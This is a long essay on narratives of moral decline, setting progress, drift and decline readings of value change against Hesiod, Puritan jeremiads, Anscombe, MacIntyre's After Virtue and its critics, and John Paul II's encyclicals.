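# Narratives of moral decline as a reading of modern value change

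## Progress, drift or decline: three readings of changing values

Value change is a shift over time in what a society's members prize, permit or condemn. Most societies once allowed slavery and now condemn it, and many once punished blasphemy and no longer do. Hardly anyone disputes that values change, but people disagree about how to judge the changes. Some see moral progress, meaning improvement by a stated moral standard. Others see drift, meaning change that tracks no moral standard, so that its direction has no moral merit. A long line of poets, preachers and philosophers has seen moral decline, meaning loss by a stated moral standard. Decline becomes corruption when it also damages people's ability to see what they have lost.

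Divorce shows how a single change can attract all three descriptions. A century ago, in much of Europe and North America, divorce brought disgrace, and courts commonly refused it unless one spouse proved adultery or some other fault. The norm against divorce has since weakened across most of the West. A reformer calls this a liberation, because wives could leave violent husbands and a failed marriage no longer disgraced a person for life. A more detached observer calls it a fashion. In this view, opinion moved one way for some decades and could as easily move back, and people approve of the present norm mainly because they grew up with it. A traditionalist calls it a loss, because children had depended on marriage being a binding promise, and a promise that either spouse may drop doesn't bind them very much.

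The reformer, the traditionalist and the detached observer could agree on every statute and statistic about divorce. The reformer and the traditionalist disagree about the standard, because she ranks the freedom to leave above the permanence of the vow and he does the reverse. The detached observer disagrees with both of them about causes. He thinks that whatever changed people's minds was not sensitive to whether divorce is right or wrong. A change can therefore be both drift and decline, since a culture may drift towards values that are far worse by the traditionalist's standard. But if the change came about by drift, the change itself is not evidence for or against the new norm.

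The question matters for artificial intelligence because some people argue that values have always changed, so value change driven by AI would only continue a normal process. That argument depends on how one judges the process, since past change is a reason to want more only if it brought progress rather than loss.

Of the three readings, progress has the most distinguished philosophical history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* traces the idea's rise to the Enlightenment, when philosophers came to see history as tending toward freedom rather than as a sequence of random events. In stronger versions of this view, world history has its own goal, and progress happens largely regardless of what individuals do.

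*Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, sketches a way to test progress against drift. It represents a culture's values as twenty-six dials, each running from −1 to +1. One society might set racial egalitarianism at +0.8 and another at −0.3; one might set sexual purity at +0.4 and another at 0, treating it as a matter of taste. If values take a random walk, no setting is hard to leave, and trends peter out or reverse. If history bends toward justice, societies tend to move toward the correct settings and stay near them. A society that starts at −0.6 on a dial whose correct setting is +0.8 will work its way up, with relapses. In principle, a survey of moral values across many cultures and several centuries could test for this pattern, though Schwitzgebel grants that it would be difficult to do well. One difficulty is that a random walk with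 momentum will look like an arc for a long while, so he thinks comparing cultures would reveal more than studying the history of any one.

Even a clear result would not rule out decline, because whatever is pulling values could be pulling them toward bad ones. Schwitzgebel added a version of this point on the day he published, crediting François Kammerer. He suggested that values might shift toward whatever suits capitalism, which would give history a direction but not a moral one. Under the definitions used here, even a steady shift of that kind would be drift, because the values would be tracking economic advantage.

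Schwitzgebel also takes seriously a simpler objection to progress. Anyone who accepts the moral views of the day will find, almost as a matter of logic, that history has been moving toward them. A Spartan who accepted Spartan values would have thought that we were the ones who were mistaken. Believers in decline avoid this problem, since they think worse of the present than most of their contemporaries do, but they have the opposite one. Someone who assumes that the standards of his childhood, or of his church's founders, are correct will see every departure from them as a decline.

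### The parts of a decline narrative

A decline narrative identifies an earlier and better condition, a cause of its loss, and signs of that loss today. Most also describe how the loss spreads from one generation or institution to the next, and many explain why the people affected do not notice.

A sermon from colonial Massachusetts contains a baseline, signs of loss and a cause. Samuel Danforth preached *A Brief Recognition of New-Englands Errand into the Wilderness* to the colony's assembly on election day in May 1670. He asked whether its people had forgotten that they had crossed the Atlantic to worship God in what they held to be the pure biblical way. His baseline is "our first and best times", when settlers arranged their business around worship and went over the sermon at home with their children and servants. The signs of loss are pride, quarrelling, covetousness, luxury and drunkenness.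 He rejects the idea that God has become less generous and mainly blames unbelief, but also worldly cares.

Danforth's explanation of decline is partly psychological. He argues that affection for a new ministry often rests on its novelty, which wears off. It is also generational. Thomas Shepard, who wrote the preface to the printed sermon, feared the rise of people who were strangers to the founders' first intention. Danforth adds that a congregation might not notice the decline because the coldness grows "secretly", few people remain who saw the early churches, and the services go on as before.

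Each part of a decline narrative can be wrong independently of the others. People may remember the past as better than it was. The loss may be real but the proposed cause wrong, or the signs may have a more ordinary explanation, as when a port has more taverns because it is getting richer. The choice of baseline also assumes a standard of what is good, often without argument. Danforth lists fervent zeal against heretics among the virtues of the first settlers, but a reader who values religious toleration will count the loss of that zeal as a gain.

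The explanation of why people fail to notice decline needs the most care. It can be true, since habits do fade without anyone deciding to drop them. But it can also turn disagreement into evidence of decline, because a preacher can take a congregation's admission of coldness as confirmation and its denial as a sign of how far the decline has gone. Danforth at least asked the old people present to compare the churches they saw now with the ones they remembered, and they could in principle have told him he was wrong.

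### Gold, iron and the feet of Dharma

Stories of moral decline go back at least to the Greek poet Hesiod, who lived around 700 BC and describes five races of mortals in *Works and Days*. The golden race lived like gods, without toil or grief. The silver race was foolish and neglected its sacrifices, and the bronze race loved violence and destroyed itself. The fourth race, the heroes who fought at Thebes and Troy, was "nobler and more righteous" than the bronze. Hesiod belongs to the fifth race, of iron, and wishes he had died before it or been born after it, which suggests that he did not think the iron race had to be the last. The gods make each race afresh, so the silver race did not degenerate from the golden one. Hesiod describes a process of decline only within the iron race, and he puts much of it in the future: children will dishonour their parents, oaths will count for nothing, and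 men will praise the evil-doer.

The Hindu tradition has four ages, or yugas. *The Laws of Manu*, a Sanskrit code of law and duty, likens Dharma, the sacred moral order, to a creature that stands on four feet in the first age and loses one in each age that follows. Groff (2021), in *The Laws of Manu, Chapter 1*, dates the code to about 100 BCE and notes serious debate about its age. The code attributes the decline to unjust gain, theft, falsehood and fraud. Human life, four hundred years long in the first age, shortens by a quarter in each later one. This scheme differs from a plain lament because the cycle of creation and destruction repeats endlessly, so no loss is final, and because each age has its own duties. Austerity is the chief virtue of the first age, and generosity is the chief virtue of the last, which Hindu tradition takes to be the present one. A generous person today therefore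 meets the standard of the age, even though the age is far below the first.

In New England, lamenting moral decline became an institution. A synod met at Boston in 1679 to work out why God was afflicting the colony. *The Result of the 1679 General Synod* lists twelve provocations, beginning with "a great and visible decay of the power of Godliness". *Errand Into the Wilderness* (Miller, 1953) summarizes the other eleven, which include sleeping at sermons, lawsuits, lying to customers, poor people dressing above their station, and labourers asking for too much pay. By the end of the century preachers were using the list as a handbook and adding new vices as they appeared.

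Miller doubts that anyone should take these sermons, known as jeremiads after the prophet Jeremiah, at face value. An economic historian could read the same complaints as a record of social progress, since they were prompted by a moving frontier, new trade and people of low rank growing rich. He also thinks the sermons worked as a kind of ritual: after confessing its sins, the community felt free to go on committing them. This interpretation is hard to prove, but if it is even partly right, how much a society laments is a poor measure of how much it has lost.

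People have long complained of moral decline, and surveys still find majorities who believe that morals are getting worse. This persistence is a common reason for dismissing the complaints. It does make them poor evidence of decline, but it doesn't show that morals aren't declining, which has to be checked separately. The older complaints were not obviously false, either. New England did turn toward commerce and away from the discipline of its founders, much as Danforth feared, and those who welcome the change disagree with him about the standard rather than the facts.

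The age of decline stories does not make the modern versions more credible. Greek, Indian and Puritan writers may all report a decline because they share an insight, or because they share the habit of remembering youth fondly. They also describe different declines, at different dates and by different standards, so their accounts do not corroborate one another. Hesiod and the Laws of Manu make decline part of the order of the cosmos, a claim no one can check. Modern writers mostly blame things whose history can be studied, such as churches, markets, philosophical doctrines or machines, so their accounts have to be judged on whether those things had the effects claimed.

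### Conduct, beliefs, concepts and judgement

People who say that morality has declined may mean any of four things, and much of the argument about this goes wrong because the two sides mean different things.

They may mean conduct, such as how often people steal, cheat, leave their families or help a stranger. Most of the Boston synod's list concerns conduct. Or they may mean moral beliefs, which are what people think is right and wrong. Hesiod's prediction that men will come to praise the evil-doer is about belief. By his standard, that would be a change for the worse even if evil deeds became no more common.

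Moral concepts, such as a vow, honour or a duty, are the ideas people use to frame their beliefs, and they are harder to observe. Suppose two people both tell an interviewer that marriage is a serious commitment. One means a promise that holds even after the wish to keep it has gone, and the other means a sincere plan to stay for as long as things go well. A survey would count them as agreeing. If most of a society moved from the first meaning to the second, the survey would miss the change. Alasdair MacIntyre's complaint about modern moral language concerns this kind of change.

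The last is the capacity for judgement, by which people see what a particular case requires and feel moved to do it. Hesiod pictures its loss at the end of the iron age, when Aidos and Nemesis leave the earth. The translator glosses them as shame at wrongdoing and indignation against the wrongdoer. Without them, people could still recite the rules but would feel nothing when they or others broke them.

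Evidence about how people behave need not bear on what they believe. Schwitzgebel separates the two when he asks whether societies improve in their expressed attitudes, though maybe not in their behaviour. His example is aggressive war, which is now widely condemned but still goes on. Danforth saw the opposite combination in congregations that kept up every outward observance while losing the conviction behind it. Divorce rates can mislead in the same way. A rate may fall because fewer couples marry, which would not show that people believe in the permanence of marriage again. Likewise, a falling crime rate is good evidence against the claim that people behave worse than they used to, but almost none against the claim that they have lost the idea of a vow.

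Conversely, a list of crimes cannot prove a thesis about concepts, a point that writers who argue for decline tend to overlook. They can plausibly say that lost concepts will sooner or later affect what people do, but then they must say which conduct should worsen and roughly when, and good news about that conduct counts against them. If they say instead that the loss might never show in anything people do or say, neither good nor bad news can count for or against their thesis, and it becomes hard to see how they found out about the loss.

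## Moral language separated from its foundations: Anscombe and MacIntyre

Elizabeth Anscombe and Alasdair MacIntyre both claimed that modern people have lost moral concepts while keeping the words. Their work suggests a way to check this for any moral word that people use with great force. The word has outlasted its concept if people no longer believe what they would have to believe for it to mean what they seem to mean by it.

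The British philosopher Anscombe, a Catholic, examined the word "ought" in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She saw nothing odd in everyday uses such as saying that a machine ought to have oil because it runs badly without it. In its moral use, though, the word suggests an absolute verdict, like "guilty" in a court. She traced this sense to Christians, who took their ethics from the Torah and so thought of good conduct as obedience to divine law. Over many centuries, "ought" came to mean "is bound", as by a law. Aristotle, who did without this idea, could call an act unjust, disgraceful or impious but had no general word for "wrong".

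When belief in a divine lawgiver faded, people went on saying "ought" with the same emphasis. Anscombe compared them to a society that has abolished and forgotten its criminal law and criminal courts but still has the notion "criminal". A philosopher observing that society might conclude that a special feeling gave the word its sense. She thought David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, had explained obligation in this way.

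Hume denied that we can derive a statement about what ought to be from a statement about what is. Anscombe thought he was right about the moral "ought" but wrong about much else. If a customer orders potatoes and the grocer delivers them and sends a bill, then in normal circumstances we can infer from these facts that the customer owes the money. We can also work out what a plant needs from facts about the plant, whether or not anyone wants it to flourish. But in Anscombe's view, the moral "ought" doesn't follow from any facts, because it has become a word of "mere mesmeric force", with a strong psychological effect but no concept behind it.

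Anscombe considered possible replacements for the divine lawgiver. She rejected the norms of a society because those norms can be bad. She found Kant's idea that each person legislates for himself absurd, since a legislator needs superior power, and compared it to calling every private decision a majority vote of one to nil. She objected that someone who looks for laws in nature may conclude that the strong should eat the weak, and that a contract binds only people who know they have made one. She took most seriously the idea that human beings have a full set of virtues in the way they have a full set of teeth. But that idea is close to Aristotle's thinking, and a norm of this kind is not a law.

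Anscombe's criticism of moral vocabulary is hardly a story of decline, since she thought ethics would improve if philosophers stopped saying "morally wrong" and said "unjust" or "untruthful" instead. But she was alarmed by a change in what philosophers were prepared to allow. She could not find one well-known English academic moralist, from Henry Sidgwick in the late nineteenth century onwards, whose theory ruled out killing the innocent whatever the consequences. She named this outlook consequentialism. It contradicted the Hebrew and Christian ethic, and its defenders seemed unaware of this. The loss of the prohibition matters more than the emptiness of the term "morally wrong", at least to anyone who might be executed for a crime they didn't commit.

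Anscombe's argument about the word "ought" is weaker than it looks. "Disaster" once implied an unlucky star, but people who reject astrology can still use it to describe floods and earthquakes. Her case against "ought" therefore depends on the claim that the word has nothing comparable left to describe. A secular philosopher can answer that having an obligation means being answerable to other people, who may fairly demand that we act and blame us if we don't. Anscombe would ask where they got the authority. But one can also ask why anyone has to obey God. She thought that question was confused, like asking a court to rule on whether to accept its rulings. But if a divine command can bind without a further command behind it, it isn't obvious why a fair demand from other people can't.

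Anscombe's dating of this change is also odd. She held that Protestants had in substance given up the idea of divine law at the Reformation, because they taught that God gave the law to show people that they cannot keep it. Yet the Protestant synod at Boston in 1679 still treated sins as offences that God punishes. Many believers still think of God as a lawgiver, so for them "ought" is not left over from an abandoned belief.

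### A catastrophe nobody remembers

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) extended Anscombe's suspicion from one word to the whole moral vocabulary. MacIntyre, a Glasgow-born philosopher who taught mainly in the United States and died in May 2025, came to the problem through politics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he began as a Marxist and in the late 1950s was looking for a Marxist ethics that could justify condemning Stalinism on rational grounds rather than personal distaste. The search eventually led him to reject Marxism and turn to Aristotle.

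MacIntyre's *After Virtue* opens with a thought experiment. The public blames scientists for a series of environmental disasters. Mobs lynch them and burn their books, and the government ends science teaching. Much later, people try to revive science from charred pages and half-remembered theories. Children memorise the surviving parts of the periodic table. Adults argue over rival theories with no agreed way to settle the arguments, and almost nobody realises that none of this is science. MacIntyre hypothesises that moral language today is in the same condition.

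Chow, in a *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition)*, points out that the scene alludes to Walter Miller's science fiction novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, and Laidlaw (2016) calls it "a kind of Just-So Story". An obvious difficulty is that no historian has recorded the catastrophe. MacIntyre replies that academic history, like the university teaching of ethics, began after the damage and takes the damaged state for normal. He may be right, but Danforth explained his congregations' failure to notice in much the same way. Malik (2012), in *a book in progress*, says of the ruined science that people don't understand that they don't understand. Readers who aren't already persuaded need signs of the damage that they can check for themselves.

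MacIntyre's main evidence is the state of public argument about war, abortion and justice. Some Americans argue that abortion is murder and should be illegal, others that a woman has the right to decide about her own pregnancy. In political philosophy, John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off, while Robert Nozick held that people are entitled to whatever they fairly acquired, however unequal the result. Each conclusion follows from its premises, but Rawls's argument starts from need and Nozick's from entitlement, and the two sides have no common measure for weighing them. MacIntyre also noticed that neither philosopher gives a basic role to desert, although ordinary people often complain that someone didn't deserve what he got. He took this appeal to desert to be a fragment of an older view of justice.

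A common explanation for such deadlock is emotivism, the view that moral judgements express the speaker's attitudes and state no facts. On this view "murder is wrong" amounts to "murder, yuck", as Brad Kallenberg puts it in his chapter of Murphy, Kallenberg and Nation's *Virtues and Practices in the Christian Tradition* (2003). If emotivism is right, moral arguments never end because there are no moral facts to settle them.

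MacIntyre thought emotivism was false as an account of what moral sentences mean but close to the truth about how modern people use them. "You ought to" doesn't mean "I'd prefer you to". People who argue about abortion appeal to principles they think apply to everyone, and argue as if someone could win, which would be strange if they were only reporting their tastes. Kallenberg is wrong to add that emotivism refutes itself by denying truth to moral judgements. Emotivism is a theory about moral judgements, not one of them, so it can deny that they are true without denying its own truth.

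MacIntyre argued that when people have no shared reasons to offer, they use moral words to influence each other's feelings, whatever the words mean. He called this a culture of emotivism. Its protests are shrill, he thought, because nobody can win or lose an argument. Its typical figure is the manager, who treats ends as given and claims authority for his skill in achieving them. MacIntyre thought this claim was mostly bluff, because social science has found no laws of human behaviour that would let managers predict and control people as engineers control machines.

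MacIntyre's claim would be hard to test with a survey. He expects people to say that their moral views are objectively true, so such answers would not count against him. Cases in which people changed their minds because of reasons they already shared would be better evidence against him.

### The missing end

MacIntyre attributes the disorder to the loss of one idea, that human life has a telos, a completed state at which it aims. Moral thinking in the tradition from Aristotle through the Middle Ages had three parts: human nature as it is, untaught and unruly; human nature as it could be if it reached its telos; and the precepts that lead from the first condition to the second. Kallenberg illustrates this with a wristwatch. Because a watch is for telling the time, it is a plain fact that a watch that loses an hour a day is a bad one. Similarly, if human life has a purpose, then "you ought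 to be honest" can be a fact about what fulfilling that purpose requires.

Between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, educated Europeans stopped believing that human beings have a telos, or true end. The new physics explained motion without purposes, and explaining people by their purposes came to seem backward. Protestant theologians and some Catholics also taught that the Fall had damaged reason too badly for it to discover man's true end. This left moral precepts and human nature as it is, but the precepts had been designed to correct that nature. MacIntyre says that the Enlightenment project of justifying morality had to fail because philosophers were trying to derive the precepts from the same nature the precepts were meant to correct.

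MacIntyre reads the history of ethics as a series of such attempts. Denis Diderot appealed to desire but had no way to choose between conflicting desires. Hume appealed to sympathy but couldn't explain why it should prevail over other passions, or why the morality it supported looked so much like that of the comfortable English. Kant appealed to reason, arguing that people should act only on principles they could consistently will everyone to follow. MacIntyre objected that "Persecute all those who hold false religious beliefs" and "Always eat mussels on Mondays in March" both pass this test. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard gave up on proof. He held that a person must choose between living for pleasure and living by duty, and that no reason can guide the choice, because reasons of duty count only with someone who has already chosen duty.

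A Kantian would reply that Kant's test shows which acts are permissible, and that eating mussels on Mondays is permissible. The persecutor is a harder case, although Kant also required people to treat others as ends in themselves, which persecutors rarely do. MacIntyre's argument that the project had to fail shows only that rules made to correct human nature are hard to derive from that nature. A philosopher can change the rules instead, and some did. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, argued in papers he never published that sex between men should not be a crime. MacIntyre separately objects to utilitarians that "happiness" covers too many unlike things for anyone to add them up, but that is an ordinary philosophical objection and does not depend on his claim about a lost telos.

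The least supported part of MacIntyre's account is the link between philosophers and everyone else. Very few eighteenth-century Europeans read Kant. MacIntyre believed that philosophers put into words the morality their society already lives by, so a failure in philosophy is a sign of trouble in the wider society. But this doesn't establish that the philosophical failure caused the trouble, and *After Virtue* doesn't show in much detail how villagers in 1800 lost the idea that life has a purpose, or whether they did.

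MacIntyre thought that if the Enlightenment failed, only two options remained. One was to follow Friedrich Nietzsche, who saw that people had come to use appeals to objective morality to disguise their own will, and concluded that the strong should invent their own values. The other was to ask whether Europeans had been right to reject Aristotle.

### Chess, sweets and the unity of a life

MacIntyre couldn't simply go back to Aristotle, whose account of the human telos, or purpose, rested on a biology that MacIntyre thought nobody could still accept and on the life of the Greek city-state, which no longer exists. In *After Virtue* he looked for purposes in social life instead, starting from what he called practices. A practice is a cooperative activity with its own standards and with goods that people can obtain only by taking part in it. Kallenberg counts tennis and medicine as practices,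 but not hitting a backhand or gargling mouthwash.

MacIntyre explains the idea with a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants sweets. An adult offers him 50 cents' worth of sweets a week for playing, and another 50 cents' worth for winning. While sweets are his only reason to play, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time, one hopes, he comes to care about the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess demands, and then he would defeat only himself by cheating.

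Sweets, like money and status, are external goods, because there are always other ways to get them. The satisfactions of good chess are internal goods, because people can get them only by playing chess or a game very like it. On this account, a virtue is first of all a quality people need to achieve internal goods. A chess player needs the honesty not to cheat and the humility to learn from better players.

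This gives the decline thesis a mechanism we can look for in actual institutions. A practice needs an institution to keep it going, as chess needs clubs and medicine needs hospitals. Institutions have to attend to money and rank, so they are always liable to sacrifice the internal goods to the external ones. A hospital could treat more patients every year while its doctors forgot what good doctoring is. Angier, in *MacIntyre's After Virtue at 40*, thinks this idea alone ensures the lasting significance of *After Virtue*. It is also the part of MacIntyre's theory that depends least on his history of philosophy.

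MacIntyre says that people without experience of a practice are incompetent to judge its internal goods. This explains how outsiders might fail to notice a loss, but insiders can also use it as an excuse to ignore complaints. Doctors long thought it good practice to keep a fatal diagnosis from the patient, and they changed their minds only under pressure from patients, other outsiders and some of their colleagues. MacIntyre conceded that a practice may even be wicked, so he needed some larger standard for judging practices.

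MacIntyre based part of his account of the virtues on the unity of a life. Suppose a stranger at a bus stop says, "The name of the common wild duck is *histrionicus histrionicus histrionicus*." Nobody can tell what she is doing until they learn, say, that she is a librarian who has mistaken her listener for a reader who had asked for the name. An action makes sense as part of a story, and the widest such story is a whole life from birth to death. MacIntyre thought of a good life as a quest in which a person learns what he is looking for partly by looking, and the virtues are also the qualities that keep him going. Micah Lott, in the volume that Angier edited, makes the natural objection that a life can have a unified story and still be bad, and that calling it a quest tells us little until we know what the quest is for.

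For MacIntyre, the rest of the answer comes from tradition. People begin their search for the good with roles, debts and unfinished arguments inherited from families, cities and churches, and they come to understand the good by continuing those arguments. He sees a tradition in good order as a long-running argument about the goods that define it, rather than the settled custom people usually picture. This difference affects what he can claim about the past.

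### Disagreement before and after

A reviewer in the Virginia Quarterly Review summarised MacIntyre as holding that Aristotelian ethics was dominant everywhere in the West until the seventeenth century. This is too neat as history, because Latin Europe had no complete version of Aristotle's *Ethics* in general circulation until the 1240s, when Augustine's influence was already eight centuries old. Peter Sedgwick, an early reviewer, described the thinkers MacIntyre discusses as "moral silhouettes", each with a few permitted gestures.

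But MacIntyre's own chapters are less tidy than the summary, and they contain much of the evidence against a golden age of agreement. Homer's heroes prized courage and loyalty to kin. By the fifth century BC no Athenian could live like Achilles, and Athenians disagreed about what should replace the heroic ideal. The sophists, who taught for pay, tended to equate virtue with whatever brings success in one's own city, so that a man should be warlike in Sparta and eloquent in Athens. Plato thought this view scandalous. Sophocles wrote tragedies in which two real duties conflict, which is impossible in Plato's system. Later the church fathers counted humility as a virtue, though Aristotle had considered it a vice.

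MacIntyre replies that these people disagreed within a common framework. They all assumed that a human life can go well or badly as a whole, and argued about what going well involves. Different lists of virtues partly reflect different practices, since a clan leader at war needs courage and a missionary needs humility. This reply has some merit, but it also weakens the contrast he needs between ancient and modern disagreement. Plato and the sophists disagreed about whether there is any virtue beyond local success, which looks at least as deep as the disagreement between Rawls and Nozick. If the moral language of Athens could survive such a dispute, a modern country's might too.

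Jeffrey Stout, an American philosopher of religion, made a related point in *Ethics after Babel* (1988). Two people can disagree about something only if they agree about much else; otherwise they would be talking about different things. Both sides of the abortion debate, for example, think that killing a child is murder and that the state may not do as it likes with a woman's body. The debates MacIntyre picked are famous because they're unresolved, and people rarely discuss what they agree on, such as that it is wrong to torture a prisoner for fun. Stout also thought that moral thinkers have always worked with fragments. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian MacIntyre came to admire most, built his ethics from Aristotle, Augustine, the Stoics and scripture, and nobody calls the result incoherent just because its parts had different origins.

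Stout's account of modern history also differs from MacIntyre's. After the Reformation, Europeans tried to run their societies on a full theory of the human good, but they could not agree on which one and killed each other over it. In Stout's view, liberal institutions grew up partly in response, among people who agreed on enough of the good to live together and saw that they should not insist on the rest. On this reading, it is odd to describe the change as the collapse of a shared morality, because the wars show that Europeans had already stopped sharing one.

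MacIntyre gave little weight to agreement on platitudes. In his Tanner Lectures of 1994 he took lying as his example. Nearly everyone agrees that lying is generally wrong, but people differ about which lies to excuse and why, and the agreement tends to fail where a decision is needed. The abortion dispute supports his view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* noted that American opinion had hardly moved since *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. But other disputes have ended. In the 1950s most white Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people, and now very few do. Campaigners changed opinion partly by appealing to principles their opponents already professed, such as equality before the law and before God. MacIntyre could say that the change came from habit and social pressure rather than reasons, in which case it would count as drift.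 Testing that claim would require studying how minds changed in each dispute, which *After Virtue* doesn't do.

So deep disagreement is weak evidence that moral language has broken down. It is at most evidence that some people don't share premises on some questions, which was also true in ancient Athens.

### Who had a place in the older order

In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that a woman who took MacIntyre's advice and looked for her good in the traditions he recommends would find herself excluded from most of the good life they describe. Homer's women are largely wives, servants and prizes. Aristotle thought that the best life consists of politics and contemplation, and that free men could live it because women and slaves did the other work. Okin complained that MacIntyre hid this exclusion by writing "men and women" where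 the writers he discussed had meant men.

MacIntyre had already condemned Aristotle's view of slaves and non-Greeks in *After Virtue*, and in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he argued that one can reject what Aristotle said about women and slaves and still keep his central claims. Okin thought this was too quick, because somebody still has to cook the meals and raise the children. If everyone is to share in the good life, everyone must also share this work, and then the good life can't be quite the one Aristotle described. She seems right. MacIntyre moved partway towards her view in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), which starts from the fact that all human beings are helpless in infancy and most are again in illness or old age. He criticised Aristotle's ideal of the proud man who is ashamed to receive help, and he put care for the dependent among the central virtues.

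Martha Nussbaum, who also draws on Aristotle, objected to the role MacIntyre gave to tradition. In "Non-Relative Virtues" (1988) she argued that people everywhere have to deal with fear, bodily appetite and the sharing of scarce things, and that courage, moderation and justice are names for dealing with these well. People from different cultures can therefore argue about these virtues without first joining one another's traditions. She quoted Aristotle's remark that people seek the good and not merely the ways of their ancestors. In "Recoiling from Reason", her review of MacIntyre's 1988 book, she accused him of preferring the order that a church's authority can impose to the disagreements that free reasoning leaves behind. The charge applies more strongly to his later, Catholic work than to *After Virtue*, which he wrote before he became a Thomist, or follower of Aquinas. The Catholic account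 of natural law has its own explanation of moral decline.

Okin and Nussbaum change what it can mean to call the end of the old scheme a loss. The polis gave a free Athenian man's life a purpose and a public in which to pursue it, while his wife and slaves had the purpose he set for them.

### Nostalgia, conservatism and defeat by one's own standards

Critics have often accused MacIntyre of nostalgia for the polis. He denied it in *After Virtue*, where he distinguished a proper sense of tradition from the habit of praising times past, and remarked that a tradition that turns into mere reverence for custom is dying or dead. He ends the book by saying that we are waiting for another St Benedict, the founder of Western monasticism, and some Christian readers have taken this as advice to withdraw from society. MacIntyre later explained that he admired Benedict for creating a new kind of institution,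 which nobody could have predicted. He wanted people to build local communities rather than restore an old regime.

He rejected conservatism just as firmly. By "modern liberal individualism" he meant the view, shared by American liberals and conservatives, that society consists of separate individuals who choose their own ends. In the preface to the third edition (2007) he called conservatism a mirror image of the liberalism it opposes, because its devotion to the free market dissolves communities as effectively as anything liberals do. Prospect's *Alasdair MacIntyre argues for a single, shared view of the good life* notes that his lasting respect for Marx's critique of capitalism set him apart from the British "Red Tory" thinkers who echoed him. David McPherson, another contributor to Angier's volume, still classes him as a conservative because he respected human limits and inherited practices,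 but makes an exception for his wholesale rejection of the present. That exception is large, because MacIntyre saw moral disorder in the state, the market and the university, which left him little to conserve.

MacIntyre still needed a way to show that Aristotle's tradition is better than its rivals, since he denied that anyone can stand outside all traditions and compare them. He sketched an answer in a 1977 essay and developed it in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*. Every tradition has problems that its members recognise and standards for solving them. Sometimes a tradition stops making progress by those standards, and its methods only produce new contradictions. To recover, its members need new ideas that solve the problems, explain why they had been so hard to solve, and preserve enough of the old beliefs for it to remain the same tradition. In Kallenberg's example, early Christians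 believed that God is one, that Jesus is divine and that Jesus is not the Father. They had no consistent way to hold all three beliefs until a group of fourth-century theologians borrowed from Platonic philosophy to frame the doctrine of the Trinity, which the Council of Constantinople adopted in 381.

MacIntyre argued that people whose tradition can't solve its own problems can sometimes learn a rival way of thinking from the inside, as one learns a second language until it feels like a first. They may then see that the rival explains their tradition's failure better than the tradition itself can, which gives them grounds, by their own standards, for admitting defeat. His model was Galileo, whose physics solved problems that late medieval natural philosophers couldn't and explained why they had been stuck.

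By this standard, a moral change was a loss if the new outlook fails at problems that the old one could handle and can't explain where the old one went wrong. MacIntyre thought that liberalism fits this description. Its philosophers set out to justify moral rules to any rational person, and after two centuries they still disagree about which rules those are. Liberals can reply that they no longer have that aim. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls looked for fair terms on which people with different views of the good could live together, and he treated lasting disagreement as the normal result of free institutions. Judged by Rawls's aim, the endless debates that MacIntyre describes are not a failure, but a liberal society would fail if it could not keep the peace between its factions.

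Aristotle's tradition has to pass the same test. Its physics failed by standards that its own members came to accept, and the idea of a telos was discarded along with it. MacIntyre therefore has to show that human life can have a purpose even if falling stones do not. In 1981 he tried to do this by appealing to practices and life stories, without using biology. By 1999 he had decided that this was a mistake, and that an account of human good must begin with what sort of animal human beings are and what they need to flourish. That brings him back to Anscombe's example of the plant. A plant plainly needs light, and a child plainly needs food and affection, but MacIntyre and his critics still disagree about whether facts of this kind can settle whether a marriage should be for life or how much a rich man owes a poor one.

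## Loss of religious authority as the cause of decline

MacIntyre and his critics disagree about whether facts about human nature can settle how people ought to live. Catholic teaching holds that they can, because God made human nature for a purpose. Natural law consists of the moral principles that follow from that nature and that reason can discover. Religious writers use this view, or a similar one from another faith, to explain modern decline. They argue that norms bind people because they come from God or from the order he created, and that when people stop believing in that order, or can't agree who speaks for it, they come to treat norms as preferences. On this account, a majority can outvote a preference and a powerful person can ignore it, so people with neither votes nor power, such as infants and the dying, lose their protection.

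The claim that morality depends on religion can mean that it depends on God or on people's belief in God. If murder is wrong because God forbids it, it stays wrong when nobody believes in God, just as a speed limit applies to a driver who missed the sign. Belief can only give people knowledge of the norm or a motive to keep it. Explaining moral decline by the loss of religious authority is therefore a claim about what people think and do once belief weakens, which historians and social scientists can check.

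### John Paul II and the eclipse of God

The Catholic version appears in two encyclicals, or papal letters, of the 1990s. Pope John Paul II issued *Veritatis Splendor* in August 1993, in response to what he saw as a systematic questioning of the Church's moral teaching. He had announced it in 1987 but wanted the new catechism to come out first, according to the official summary in Catholic Answers' *The Vatican on Veritatis Splendor*. He was arguing mainly with Catholic theologians who thought that good intentions and good results could sometimes justify acts the Church had always forbidden. He replied that some acts, such as deliberately killing the innocent, are wrong in every circumstance. Anscombe had made the same complaint against consequentialism, but the pope added a political argument, that a rule without exceptions treats the most powerful person and the poorest alike, and so protects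 people who could never win an argument about exceptions.

According to the encyclical, the loss begins when people give up the idea that reason can find a universal truth about the good. In its account, their idea of conscience then changes from applying a known law to a particular case to deciding for oneself what the law is.

John Paul II (1995), in *Evangelium Vitae*, applied this account to abortion and euthanasia. He thought modern states contradicted themselves by proclaiming human rights more solemnly than any before them while many permitted the killing of the unborn and the dying. People now claimed as rights what they had once regarded as crimes. He blamed the assumptions that only people who are at least partly independent of others have rights and that dignity depends on being able to communicate. A foetus and a patient in the last stages of dementia meet neither condition. He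 also blamed an idea of freedom that recognises no truth beyond the individual's own opinion or interest. He argued that people who are free in this sense can live together only by compromise, which makes everything negotiable, including the right to life. In his view, a parliament that votes to remove that right becomes a tyrant, even if it follows the correct procedure.

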